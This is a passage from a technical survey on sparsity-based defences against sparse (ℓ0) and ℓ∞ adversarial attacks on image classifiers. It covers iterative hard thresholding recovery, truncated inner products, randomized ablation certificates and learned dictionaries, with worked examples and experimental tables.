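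Vävinggren and colleagues use this kind of regression to find sparse principal components. Their method computes k coefficients βⱼᵀx for each input and rebuilds the input from them. During training, an imagined adversary may shift coefficient j by up to δⱼ‖βⱼ‖₁, the largest shift that an ℓ∞ attack with budget δⱼ could cause. This discourages directions with a large ℓ1 norm.

The perturbations are therefore changes to the compressed code, and they match an ℓ∞ attack on the input exactly only when k = 1. With several components, an input perturbation changes all the coefficients together, while the adversary assumed in training can push each one to its own limit. If all the δⱼ are equal, the training guards against every change to the code that an input attack could cause, as well as combinations that no input attack could produce.

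This does not make the method a tested defence. It minimises the error in rebuilding the input, which need not preserve a classifier's margins, and the researchers say they use robust optimisation to obtain sparsity, not robustness to outliers. A classifier built on the method's features would still need its own certificate. For example, for a linear classifier with weights u on the features Wx, Steunou and colleagues use the margin divided by ‖Wᵀu‖₁. The main real-data experiment in the 2026 paper covers 504 lines of wheat with 55,067 genetic markers each. The method rebuilt unseen lines about as accurately as the alternatives while using fewer markers per component.

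## Recovering an input in which a few entries were overwritten

Sparse weights help a linear classifier resist an attacker who changes every entry slightly, but they make it more vulnerable to an ℓ0 attacker, who picks t entries and overwrites them.

### How far t entries can move the score

If an attacker can set entries to any value, overwriting one entry with a nonzero weight is enough to flip the label. If the input has margin m and entry i has weight wᵢ, changing that entry by −ys/wᵢ lowers the margin by s, so any s above m flips the label. A small weight, such as 0.001, only means that the change must be larger.

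If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, overwriting pixel i moves the score by at most |wᵢ|. An attacker who changes t pixels can therefore move it by at most the sum of the t largest |wᵢ|, and the label cannot change if that sum is below the margin. For a particular image, the defender can calculate exactly how many pixels the attacker must change to lower the score by the full margin. If the true label is +1, setting a pixel with a positive weight to 0 lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ, and setting one with a negative weight to 1 lowers it by |wᵢ|(1 − xᵢ). The defender sorts these reductions and adds them from the largest down until the total reaches the margin.

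The earlier 100 × 100 problem, where the right half is all black or all white, shows how much the spread of the weights matters. A classifier with weight 1 on each of the 5,000 right-hand pixels has a margin of 2,500, so an attacker has to overwrite at least 2,500 pixels to flip the label. A classifier that uses a single right-hand pixel has a margin of 0.5, and overwriting that pixel flips the label. Both have a certified radius of 0.5 against ℓ∞ attacks.

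*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) derives a training penalty for an attacker who can make only a limited total amount of change (an ℓ1 budget). For binary features, this budget limits the number of features the attacker can change. The most the attacker can shift the classifier's score is the budget times the largest absolute weight, ‖w‖∞, so the penalty is on ‖w‖∞. It tends to make the weights equal in size, whereas the ℓ1 penalty suited to ℓ∞ attacks sets many of them to zero.

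One study compared SVMs with different penalties on spam, using 200 features recording whether particular words were present, and on malicious PDF files, using counts of 114 keywords. The SVM with the ‖w‖∞ penalty lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more features. The study also proposed a compromise, the octagonal penalty (1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞, which gave much sparser weights with reasonable security. By Hölder's inequality, this penalty equals the worst-case distortion from an attacker using both an ℓ∞ budget of 1 − ρ and an ℓ1 budget of ρ.

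Weights of similar size limit the damage each overwritten pixel can do, but those pixels still contribute to the sum. A defender can discard the most extreme terms, which the next section covers, or try to recover the original pixel values.

### Separating the image from the overwriting

The sparsifying front end would keep the large coefficients that an overwritten pixel creates, so the defence of Bafna and colleagues also uses a second kind of sparsity. The clean image has few large coefficients, and the error has few non-zero pixels, so the observed image is

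y = F⁻¹x̂ + e

where F is the transform, x̂ holds the image's coefficients (approximately k-sparse) and e is the error (exactly t-sparse). There are n pixel values and 2n unknowns, but only about k + t of the unknowns matter.

The algorithm is a form of iterative hard thresholding (IHT). It starts with x̂ = 0 and e = 0 and repeats two steps, each of which uses the estimates from the previous round:

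1. Subtract the estimated error from y, transform the result, and keep the k largest coefficients. This is the new estimate of x̂.
2. Subtract the estimated image from y and keep the t largest remaining pixel values. This is the new estimate of e.

After a fixed number of rounds, the defender converts x̂ back into an image and classifies it. The classifier was trained on images reduced to their k largest coefficients.

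A 4 × 4 image with every pixel at 0.5 illustrates the steps. We use a Hadamard basis, in which every atom has entries of ±¼ and one atom is constant, and set k = t = 1. The attacker overwrites one pixel with 1, so the true error is 0.5.

| Round | Estimated grey level | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| 3 | 0.502 | 0.531 |
| 4 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The error in the estimated grey level shrinks 16-fold every two rounds. If the attacker writes 100 instead of 1, the first estimate is 6.7, but the third is 0.89 and the fifth is 0.52. The size of the value the attacker writes affects only how many rounds the algorithm needs.

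### The restricted isometry argument

The separation can fail only if a sparse combination of atoms looks like a few isolated pixels. Bafna and colleagues rule this out with the restricted isometry property (RIP), which here means that the combined matrix [F⁻¹ I] nearly preserves the length of every vector made of a k-sparse x̂ and a t-sparse e.

Because F is orthonormal,

‖F⁻¹x̂ + e‖² = ‖x̂‖² + ‖e‖² + 2(F⁻¹x̂)ᵀe

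where all lengths are Euclidean. Only the last term can spoil the property. Suppose no entry of any atom exceeds √(c/n) in magnitude. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a k-sparse image then has no pixel larger than √(ck/n)·‖x̂‖. The error touches only t pixels, so a second use of the inequality gives

|(F⁻¹x̂)ᵀe| ≤ √(ckt/n)·‖x̂‖·‖e‖

Since 2‖x̂‖‖e‖ is at most ‖x̂‖² + ‖e‖², the squared length changes by a fraction of at most √(ckt/n). Dhaliwal and Hambrook state the constant in this form. (The original proof gets the upper half of the property by treating ‖x̂‖ + ‖e‖ as if it were the length of the combined vector, which is a slip, but the bound on the cross term repairs it.)

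Given this property, a general theorem about IHT says that the error in the combined estimate falls to at most four times ‖x̂_tail‖, the length of the discarded tail, which contains all the coefficients after the k largest. Bafna and colleagues then sharpen the result. The mistake in the estimate of e has at most 2t non-zero pixels, and spread-out atoms dilute it, so before the final selection each coefficient is wrong by

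O(√(t/n))·‖x̂_tail‖

They conclude that the combined error in the k recovered coefficients is O(√(kt/n))·‖x̂_tail‖. If the image is exactly k-sparse, the tail is zero and the algorithm's estimate converges to the original image as the rounds continue. The attack then cannot change the label given by any classifier that gets the clean image right by a positive margin, however small. No such guarantee is possible against ℓ∞ attacks in a basis with a constant atom.

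The sharper bound has two flaws. Dhaliwal and Hambrook noticed that its proof needs t to be at most of order n/k, a condition the theorem omits. The last step of the proof also assumes that small shifts in the coefficients cause only small changes in the k largest. As with the sparsifying front end, this assumption fails when the k-th and (k+1)-th largest coefficients are nearly tied, so a defender can rely on the sharper bound only if the gap between them is more than twice the largest shift. The weaker bound, a constant times the tail, still holds because the tail includes the (k+1)-th coefficient.

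### Spread-out atoms, the opposite of the ℓ∞ case

The localised atoms that Marzi and colleagues prefer against ℓ∞ attacks are a liability against ℓ0 attacks. The finest Haar atoms have entries of ±½ on a 2 × 2 block. Adding a horizontal one to a vertical one gives

½(1, −1, 1, −1) + ½(1, 1, −1, −1) = (1, 0, 0, −1)

which has only two non-zero pixels. Two images can therefore share a background, have one extra Haar atom each, and differ in just two pixels. An attacker who overwrites one pixel can turn either of them into the same picture, and no algorithm can tell which it was.

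Dhaliwal and Hambrook list wavelets among the transforms their theorem covers, and Bafna and colleagues say their method extends to wavelets. But for Haar atoms the constant c is n/4, so it grows with the size of the image and the guarantee is vacuous. A defender who expects both kinds of attack can't use the same basis against both.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem that Bafna and colleagues use requires the RIP for vectors with 3k coefficients and 3t pixels, with lengths preserved to within 10%. The cross-term bound for those vectors is 3√(ckt/n). A length of at least 0.9 times the original means a squared length of at least 0.81, so 3√(ckt/n) can be no more than 0.19, and therefore

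kt ≤ 0.004n/c

For a 28 × 28 image and the Fourier transform (c = 1), kt can be at most 3.1, which allows three coefficients and one overwritten pixel. The experiments use the two-dimensional cosine transform, whose largest entries are twice as big, so c = 4 and the limit drops to 0.79. By this calculation, the theorem does not cover even one coefficient and one overwritten pixel. The image would need to be about 200 × 200 pixels to allow one overwritten pixel with k = 40.

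This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Dhaliwal and Hambrook prove convergence under the weaker condition kt < n/(27c), which is still conservative because it does not cover the 4 × 4 example above.

If two different pairs of a k-sparse image and a t-sparse error produced the same y, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero coefficients and 2t nonzero pixels, and the matrix [F⁻¹ I] would map it to zero. The cross-term bound rules this out when √(4ckt/n) < 1, that is, when kt < n/(4c), so only one pair can then produce y.

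For the Fourier transform, no better guarantee is possible in general. The Fourier transform of a comb, a set of equal spikes at regular intervals, is also a comb. On a 28 × 28 grid, a comb with spikes every 7 rows and every 4 columns occupies 28 pixels and 28 frequencies. Suppose one image contains half of these frequencies and a second image contains the other half with reversed sign. The two images then differ in only 28 pixels, so an attacker can make them identical by changing 14 pixels in each. Here k = t = 14, so kt = 196 = n/4.

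The cosine transform also has combs, which are patterns of evenly spaced spikes with few nonzero coefficients. For example, an image with equal spikes where rows 4, 11, 18 and 25 cross columns 4, 11, 18 and 25 has 16 nonzero pixels and 16 nonzero coefficients. Recovery is therefore ambiguous when the original image has k = 8 nonzero coefficients and t = 8 pixels are overwritten.

| For a 28 × 28 image | Fourier | Cosine |
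|---|---|---|
| Original IHT theorem applies | kt ≤ 3.1 | kt ≤ 0.79 |
| Dhaliwal and Hambrook's IHT theorem applies | kt < 29 | kt < 7.3 |
| Only one explanation exists | kt < 196 | kt < 49 |
| A comb gives two explanations | kt = 196 | kt = 64 |

Bafna and colleagues used k = 40 for MNIST and k = 35 for Fashion-MNIST, with up to 55 overwritten pixels. With 30 overwritten pixels, kt is 1,200 for MNIST and 1,050 for Fashion-MNIST. With k this large, an even smaller comb is enough. Keeping the four rows but only columns 4 and 25 leaves 8 pixels and 44 cosine coefficients. Splitting these coefficients between two mid-grey images gives each image at most 23, and the images differ in 8 pixels. An attacker who may change four pixels can turn either image into the same corrupted image, so no method can guarantee recovery of every image with up to 35 or 40 cosine coefficients.

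Other published guarantees don't close the gap. Dhaliwal and Hambrook's result for basis pursuit allows k = t = 5 with the cosine transform, but the error can then be 70 times the tail. They also give a second IHT bound that holds when kt < n/(8c), which is 24.5 here, but it adds a term proportional to the length of e. This second bound always exceeds 2(‖x̂_tail‖ + ‖e‖). Their argument shows that keeping the k largest coefficients of y, without any correction, gives an error of at most that amount.

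The bounds describe the worst case, and typical errors are far smaller. In Dhaliwal and Hambrook's test on 500 MNIST images, with an average of about 1.5 overwritten pixels per image, IHT had a recovery error of 0.19, against a bound of 9.99, which is larger than the norm of a typical digit image.

*Recovery of Sparsely Corrupted Signals* (Studer, Kuppinger and colleagues, 2011) proves worst-case guarantees for general pairs of dictionaries. When the signal and the interference have equally many nonzero coefficients, such guarantees stop at about √n coefficients each, where n is the number of measurements. *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery for Pairs of General Signal Sets* (2011) calls this limit the "square-root bottleneck". *Probabilistic Recovery Guarantees for Sparsely Corrupted Signals* (2012) gets past it by treating the signal, the interference or both as random. Recovery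 then succeeds with high probability even if the number of nonzero coefficients in each grows almost in proportion to n. The worst-case limit may be so much lower because it has to cover rare signals such as combs, which are rows of evenly spaced spikes. An attacker chooses which pixels to overwrite, though, so a defender can't assume that their positions are random.

### The original experiments

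Bafna and colleagues tested the method on small convolutional networks, not linear classifiers. They used two existing ℓ0 attacks, both described in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (Zuo, Yang and colleagues, 2018). The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) changes up to a fixed number of pixels, repeatedly choosing those that do most to push the network toward a chosen wrong class. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) ℓ0 attack searches each image for the smallest set of pixels it can change to make the network misclassify it.

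| Dataset | Attack | Clean | Attacked | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | JSMA, 30 pixels | 88.5% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| MNIST | JSMA, 30 pixels | 98.7% | 41.0% | 86.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | CW | 87.8% | 0% | 85.7% |
| MNIST | CW | 99.0% | 0% | 72.8% |

The paper's introduction quotes the two Fashion-MNIST results without naming the dataset. The MNIST results are weaker, especially under CW, where the corrected network still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images. In the CW tests, the researchers gave the algorithm the number of pixels the attack had changed in each image, which a defender would not normally know.

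They also tried the adversarial patch, a printed disc that makes image classifiers classify a photograph as a toaster. The disc is about 80 pixels wide on a 224 × 224 photograph, so it covers far too many pixels for the basic algorithm. They therefore treated square blocks of the image, one at a time, as the corrupted region and kept the result in which the rest of the image was sparsest. On 700 photographs, the patch reduced a standard network's accuracy from 76.4% to 12.0%, and the correction raised it to 59.7%.

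A defence can achieve high recovery rates against these attacks without sparse recovery. Zuo and colleagues marked small, isolated spots of extreme brightness or darkness and filled them in from their surroundings. On CIFAR-10 images that had fooled the network, this raised accuracy from 0% to 87.3% for CW and 96.1% for JSMA. The method has no recovery guarantee and depends on the attacker leaving conspicuous pixels, as both attacks tend to do when aimed at an undefended network.

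### What the 2020 evaluation found

Bafna and colleagues tested only attacks on the network alone, but they also considered an attacker who knows the correction. They thought it was unclear how such an attack would work because they believed the defence was non-differentiable, which would prevent an attacker from following gradients through it.

Tramèr and colleagues found this belief to be wrong. Each round of IHT subtracts, applies a fixed linear transform and selects the largest values. While the selection stays the same, the output changes smoothly with the input, and ordinary software can compute the gradient. When Tramèr and colleagues applied the CW attack to the correction and the network together, the median number of pixels needed to fool the system was 14.8, compared with the 15 that Carlini and Wagner had reported for an undefended network.

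The evaluation is consistent with the recovery theorem. With k = 40 and t = 14.8 overwritten pixels, kt is about 590, twelve times the largest value that guarantees a unique explanation. The step from "the recovered image is close to the original" to "the label is correct" failed because nothing at these settings ensured that the recovered image was close enough.

Tramèr and colleagues had another reason to doubt the original figures. Earlier work had shown that altering 25 pixels of an MNIST digit can change how people label it, so no defence could plausibly achieve the reported 77.7% accuracy against the strongest 55-pixel attack.

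Bafna and colleagues suggested starting IHT from random values to make attacks harder, but they didn't do this in their experiments. Random starts add little where the guarantee holds, because every starting point leads to nearly the same answer, and the researchers offer no proof that the randomness helps elsewhere.

### What survives when exact recovery is impossible

A linear classifier uses only one number computed from the image, wᵀx, and it may be possible to recover that number even after an attack that makes the full image unrecoverable. *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* (Halder, Reiffers-Masson et al., 2026; first posted October 2025) determines exactly which linear quantities can still be recovered.

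In their setting, a known matrix A turns an unknown x into a list of measurements Ax, and an attacker overwrites up to q of them. Their opening example has five unknowns. Let s be the average of the first three and r the average of the last two. The measurements are s, r, s + r, s and r. Nobody can recover the five unknowns from this list, even without an attack. But if one measurement is false, the others still determine s and r.

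If two signals could have produced the same corrupted list, the clean measurements of each differ from that list in at most q places, so they differ from each other in at most 2q. A quantity uᵀx is therefore safe if u is a linear combination of the remaining rows of A whichever 2q rows are deleted. Halder and colleagues call the set of all such u the robust subspace and prove that no other linear quantities are safe. Any x that disagrees with the fewest measurements gives the correct value of every safe quantity, but computing the robust subspace is NP-hard for arbitrary matrices.

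If A has independent Gaussian entries, the whole input is recoverable when q is at most half the difference between the number of rows and the number of columns, and none of it is recoverable when q is larger. If the measurements are cosine coefficients sampled at random with repetition, a coefficient is recoverable only if it appears more than 2q times. In a simulation that drew 3,600 samples from 512 coefficients, each coefficient appeared about seven times on average, and one was recoverable at q = 8 and none at q = 9.

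The same rule shows how much the image defence depends on sparsity. If the image can be anything, each pixel is measured only once, so the robust subspace contains only zero and a single overwritten pixel leaves no linear score certain. If the defender knows in advance which atoms make up the image, the pixels are highly redundant. Suppose every image is a combination of the 16 lowest-frequency cosine atoms, four in each direction. Along any row or column, such a combination is a cubic polynomial in a cosine, so it has at most three zeros unless it is zero along the whole line. A non-zero combination is therefore non-zero on at least 25 × 25 = 625 of the 784 pixels. Two different images differ in at least that many pixels, so in principle the defender can recover all 16 coefficients after an attacker overwrites any 312.

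If the 16 atoms can be any of the 784, the comb with 16 pixels and 16 coefficients limits guaranteed recovery to at most seven overwritten pixels. Most of the difficulty comes from not knowing the support. Fixing the support to the 16 lowest frequencies leaves out the detail that real digits contain at other frequencies, and this detail acts as a small error in every pixel. Halder and colleagues assume that the measurements the attacker leaves alone are exact, and list approximate recovery under noise as future work.

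## Classifying without recovery by discarding extreme terms

A linear classifier needs only a score with the right sign, so it can work without recovering the original pixel values. Delgosha and colleagues therefore leave the overwritten entries in place and change how the classifier sums its terms. Their method, FilTrun (short for "filtration" and "truncation"), ignores some entries and drops the most extreme products wᵢxᵢ of the others before summing. The input has d entries, and an attacker may overwrite up to k of them with any values.

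### The truncated inner product

The classifier computes the k-truncated inner product ⟨w, x⟩ₖ by multiplying each entry of x by its weight, sorting the products, removing the k largest and k smallest, and adding up the rest.

For example, take w = (1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1), x = (2, 1, −3, −1, −2, 1, 3) and b = 0. The products are 2, 1, 3, −1, 2, 1 and 3. The ordinary score is 11, and the truncated score for k = 1 is 9, because the truncated classifier drops one 3 and the −1. If an attacker changes the first entry of x to −50, the ordinary score falls to −41 and the label flips. The truncated classifier drops the −50 and one 3, which leaves a score of 6, so its label stays the same.

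Delgosha and colleagues prove that for any attacked version x′ of x,

|⟨w, x′⟩ₖ − wᵀx| ≤ 8k·maxᵢ|wᵢxᵢ|

M is the largest magnitude among the clean products, so the attacker cannot increase it. The proof first truncates the clean products, which removes 2k terms and changes the sum by at most 2kM. It then compares the clean and attacked truncated sums. Any product larger in magnitude than M after the attack must be one the attacker overwrote, and truncation removes it. Between the two truncated sums, at most 2k terms leave, at most 2k enter, and at most k stay but change by up to 2M each. These changes add at most 6kM, so the total change is at most 8kM.

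The constant can be reduced from 8 to 2. Lowering a product never raises the truncated sum, so an attacker working against the label +1 should make k products very negative. Truncation then discards those k and the k largest of the others. The attacker does the most damage by overwriting the k largest products, and the truncated sum is then the clean sum minus its 2k largest terms. In the example, the lowest possible truncated score is 11 − 3 − 3 = 5.

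This gives the defender an exact certificate for a single input. A label of +1 is safe against every attack on k entries if the sum of the clean products plus b stays positive after the 2k largest products are removed. For a label of −1, the sum must stay negative after the 2k smallest are removed. The calculation takes one sort and makes no assumption about the data.

The certificate also shows why truncation doesn't combine well with sparse weights. If b = 0 and only 2k of the products favour the true label, removing those 2k leaves none that favour it.

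Truncation can also reduce robustness unnecessarily when pixel values have a limited range. In the earlier 100 × 100 problem, the attack and truncation together can lower the equal-weight classifier's score on a white image from 2,500 to 2,500 − 2k, so the number of pixels the attacker needs drops from 2,500 to 1,250. Changing b from −2,500 to −(2,500 − k) brings that number back to 2,500. A defender who adds truncation should therefore refit b.

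### Which entries to drop

Delgosha and colleagues analyse FilTrun in the two-class Gaussian model used earlier for sparse weights, but also allow correlated entries with different variances. If the entries are independent, the strength of entry i is |μᵢ|/σᵢ, where σᵢ is its standard deviation. They scale the problem so that the squared strengths add up to 1, so the lowest possible error without an attack is Q(1), or 15.9%.

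The filtration step drops the strongest entries, which may seem backwards. Their example has one entry of strength d^(−1/3), while the others have strength close to 1/√d. For a million entries, that is 0.01 against about 0.001. If the classifier keeps the strong entry, their guarantee covers budgets up to roughly d^(1/3), or 100. If it drops the entry, the guarantee extends to roughly √d, or 1,000. (Both figures ignore logarithms, which matter a great deal, as shown below.)

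The exact worst case, by contrast, shows that the classifier in this example can safely keep the strong entry. The 8k bound treats every lost term as if it were as large as the largest, but only one product can come from that entry. Losing the 2k largest products therefore reduces the sum by only slightly more with the entry than without it.

Filtration matters when there are many strong entries, because the attack and the truncation together can then remove those entries' positive products and leave their negative ones, which may outweigh the rest of the sum.

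### Equal signal in every entry

The simplest case has mean 1/√d and variance 1 in every entry. Filtration doesn't improve the bound here, and the robust error of the truncated classifier is at most

1/√(2 ln d) + Q(1 − 16k√(2 ln d)/√d)

If k grows more slowly than √(d/ln d), the first term tends to zero and the second to Q(1) as d increases. The classifier therefore neutralises the attack completely in the limit of large d.

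At realistic sizes the formula is much less useful. For d = 784 and k = 1, the bound is 113%. For d = 1,000,000, it is below 50%, the error of random guessing, only up to k = 5. This limit comes from the proof and may not apply to the method. The table compares the published bound with the classifier's approximate robust error in the exact worst case, calculated from the expected sizes of the 2k largest products.

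| Entries | Overwritten | Published bound | Truncated sum | Vote by sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0 | 43% | 16% | 22% |
| 784 | 1 | over 100% | 22% | 24% |
| 784 | 5 | over 100% | 47% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 35% | 16% | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 47% | 17% | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | over 100% | 27% | 24% |

The truncated sum does better than guessing up to k = 5 for 784 entries and up to about k = 134 for a million. This is far better than the bound but far below √d, which is 28 and 1,000 respectively.

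The last column is for voting, an even simpler classifier that adds up the signs of the products wᵢxᵢ. Overwriting one entry changes this sum by at most 2. Voting ignores the size of each product, so its clean error is higher, but it is more robust than truncation once k is large enough. Truncation is asymptotically optimal, but a defender with only a few hundred entries should compare the two before choosing it.

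FilTrun's rule for choosing entries has the same problem at small sizes. It discards the strongest entries until their strengths add up to k·ln d. With 784 equal entries, it discards about a quarter of them for k = 1. For k = 5, the discarded strengths would have to add up to 33, but the total for all 784 entries is only 28.

### An attack that erases the label

To show that no classifier can do much better as d grows, Delgosha and colleagues construct an attack that makes the overwritten entries independent of the label. In the equal-signal case, suppose the label is +1. Positive values are slightly more common in this class than in the other, and the attacker removes exactly the excess. An entry with value x > 0 keeps its value with probability e^(−2x/√d), and otherwise the attacker replaces it with a random number between −1 and 1. Values below zero stay as they are. For the label −1,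 the attacker does the same with the signs reversed. (The published definition swaps the probabilities of keeping and replacing, but the densities derived from it match this version.)

After the attack, every entry has the same distribution in both classes, so even a classifier that knows the attacker's method can only guess. The attack replaces about 0.8√d entries on average, or 22 when d = 784. A budget of 35 is enough for more than 99% of inputs of this size, though the theorem allows a larger budget of √d·ln d, or 187. The limit for the best possible classifier on 784 entries is therefore between 10 overwritten entries, where voting still beats guessing, and about 35.

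When strengths differ, the attacker can erase some entries and leave the others. The error then need not jump from 15.9% to 50% at √d. In one of the paper's examples, the entries form blocks that double in size, each carrying the same share of the squared signal. Against a budget of d^α, the best error tends to Q(√(1 − 2α)), which is 24% for α = ¼ and reaches 50% at α = ½. (The paper omits the square root in its final formula, though its own definitions require it.)

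The upper and lower bounds match, up to logarithmic factors, only when the entries are independent. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so these bounds do not establish a √d threshold for images.

*Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022) extends the equal-signal result beyond Gaussian noise. The entries must still be independent, with mean ±c/√d and a known noise density q. For each entry x, the classifier replaces the product with the log-likelihood ratio ln[q(x − c/√d)/q(x + c/√d)], which measures how strongly x supports one label over the other. It then discards the most extreme ratios and sums the rest.

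The threshold is again √d. If the budget is below d^(½ − δ) for some fixed δ > 0, the robust error tends to the lowest error possible without an attack, Q(c√I), where I is the Fisher information of the noise (1 for standard Gaussian noise). Above d^(½ + δ), no classifier does better than guessing in the limit. The theorem requires a smooth density that is positive everywhere, which excludes uniform noise and the Laplace distribution, whose density has a sharp peak.

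### Truncation in neural networks

In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) apply truncation to the first layer of a network, where each neuron computes an inner product with the input. They combine it with adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data. They prove that in the Gaussian model, a truncated sum with the most robust weights is asymptotically optimal. It needs no separate filtration step, because giving an entry a weight of zero has the same effect as dropping it.

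Their networks discard the 10 largest and 10 smallest products. For MNIST, they used five fully connected layers. For CIFAR-10, they placed truncation before the first layer of VGG-19, a standard convolutional network, an extension they describe as heuristic. The main attack was sparse-rs, a random search that tries different sets of pixels and uses only the network's outputs. It could set pixels far outside the normal range. All the networks in the table below had adversarial training, and the last three columns give accuracy after increasingly long searches.

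| Network | Clean | Pixels | 300 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.0% | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.7% | 3 | 95.5% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.7% | 8 | 85.9% | 73.2% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 87.7% | 3 | 64.5% | 52.7% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-10, truncated | 87.3% | 3 | 77.7% | 71.7% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10, truncated | 87.3% | 8 | 70.7% | 61.3% | 53.1% |

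Truncation clearly helps, and it barely lowers clean accuracy compared with adversarial training alone. But accuracy under attack is still falling at 5,000 queries, most steeply for the larger attacks, so the last column is not a safe estimate of robust accuracy. The researchers also didn't try an attack that uses the network's gradients. More recent attacks use them, including the one in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), but it is unclear whether anyone has run these attacks against these networks.

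Much of truncation's benefit comes from blocking impossible pixel values. A second attack, the Pointwise Attack, adds salt-and-pepper noise and then restores as many pixels as it can while keeping the label wrong. With pixels up to 100 times outside their normal range, the attack had to change a median of 1 pixel to fool the ordinary MNIST network and 17 to fool the truncated one. With pixels kept within the normal range, the medians were 13 for the ordinary network and 21 for the truncated one. A system that checks its inputs would reject impossible values, so the second comparison is more relevant to most defenders.

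### Certifying a label by vote

Randomized ablation gives a guarantee for neural networks as well as for linear classifiers. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) hide all but s randomly chosen pixels, classify what remains, and repeat this thousands of times. The final label is the one chosen most often.

An overwritten pixel can affect a vote only if it is among the s visible ones. If the attacker changes k of the d pixels, the share of selections that contain at least one of them is

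Δ = 1 − C(d − k, s)/C(d, s)

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s pixels from d. No label's share of the vote can change by more than Δ, so a label with a share above ½ + Δ is safe. For MNIST with s = 45 and k = 8, Δ is 0.38, and the label needs 88% of the vote. Even a unanimous vote certifies at most 11 pixels at this setting. Hiding more pixels reduces Δ but also makes each vote less accurate.

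Levine and Feizi's certificates hold with 95% confidence for each image, because the classifier can only estimate the vote from samples. The certificates don't depend on which values the attacker writes. Beliaev and colleagues state that randomized ablation is ineffective against pixels far outside the normal range, but they did not test this claim, and the proof contradicts it.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, remove the randomness. They divide the pixels into separate groups and train a small network on each, so an overwritten pixel can change only one vote. If the winning label has 40 votes and the runner-up has 15, moving 12 votes from the winner to the runner-up leaves the winner ahead by 28 to 27, so the certified radius is 12 pixels. They enlarge the radius with a run-off between the top two labels. The guarantee also covers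 an attacker who alters the same pixels in the training images.

The table shows the median certified radius in pixels, counting misclassified images as failures, with clean accuracy in brackets. The middle row gives Hammoudeh and Lowd's measurements for randomized ablation, using a later, tighter analysis of the method.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi | 8 (96.7%) | 7 (78.3%) | 16 (61.0%) |
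| Ablation, tighter analysis | 10 (93.1%) | 10 (64.7%) | – |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd | 12 (87.2%) | 13 (62.4%) | – |

The larger radii come with lower accuracy. But at a median radius of 10, Hammoudeh and Lowd's method is more accurate than ablation on both datasets, with 96.1% on MNIST and 75.0% on CIFAR-10.

If the attacker must use a single compact patch, defences designed for patches can certify more images. For 5 × 5 squares on CIFAR-10, the best patch defence in Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison certifies 60.0% of images. Their own method certifies 41.0%, but it allows the 25 pixels to be anywhere.

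It is unclear whether any work from 2025 or 2026 has improved on these medians for images. For text, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies a detector of harmful requests built on GPT-4o by classifying many randomly altered copies of each request. The average certified radius is 2.02 changed tokens (words or word fragments).

For images, *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) speeds up exact checking of existing networks. It builds on CoVerD, a program from *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024). CoVerD covers every choice of k pixels with a smaller number of larger pixel sets, then tries to prove that arbitrary changes within each set leave the label unchanged.

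The 2025 improvement tightens the bound on how much k pixels can change the output of a linear function. It adds up the k most harmful changes instead of multiplying the worst one by k. For a linear classifier, this sum is the exact calculation described in the previous section. The tighter bound made verification between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster on CoVerD's hardest benchmarks.

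## Using a learned dictionary in place of a fixed basis

The sparsifying front end uses one basis for every image, but wavelets suit edges, cosines suit regular texture, and many images contain both. A defender can pool both sets of atoms or fit new ones to the training images. For digits, the fitted atoms might be whole pen strokes. A collection of p atoms for inputs with d entries is called a dictionary, and it is overcomplete if p is larger than d. The recovery method of Bafna and colleagues already used an overcomplete dictionary, made of n image atoms and n single pixels.

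Extra atoms allow sparser codes (lists of coefficients), but the defender can no longer find a code by taking the dot product of the input with each atom, as in an orthonormal basis. For example, with the atoms D₁ = (1, 0), D₂ = (0, 1) and D₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the input x = (0.6, 0.8) equals D₃, but it also equals 0.6D₁ + 0.8D₂ and infinitely many other combinations. Its dot products with the atoms are (0.6, 0.8, 1), and combining the atoms with those coefficients gives 2x instead of x.

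### The lasso encoder and mutual coherence

The usual way to pick one code is to solve a lasso problem:

φ(x) = the z that minimises ½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁

The columns of D are the atoms, each of length 1. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second favours codes with few non-zero coefficients. In this section λ is the sparsity penalty, not the smallest retained coefficient. With λ = 0.2, the code for the example is (0, 0, 0.8), because the lasso solution uses only D₃ and its coefficient is shrunk by λ.

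If the atoms are orthonormal, the lasso soft-thresholds every coefficient by λ. For any dictionary, a perturbation moves the lasso reconstruction Dφ(x) no farther than it moves the input. Keeping only the K largest coefficients can instead amplify an attack when the Kth and (K+1)th largest are nearly equal in magnitude.

The code itself can still change a lot if two atoms are nearly parallel, because very different coefficients then give almost the same image. Mutual coherence, μ = max |DᵢᵀDⱼ| over all pairs of different atoms, measures this risk. It is 0 for an orthonormal basis, 0.8 in the example, and always above 0 for an overcomplete dictionary. With 120 atoms in 100 dimensions, μ is at least 0.041 by the Welch bound from coding theory.

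### The encoder gap

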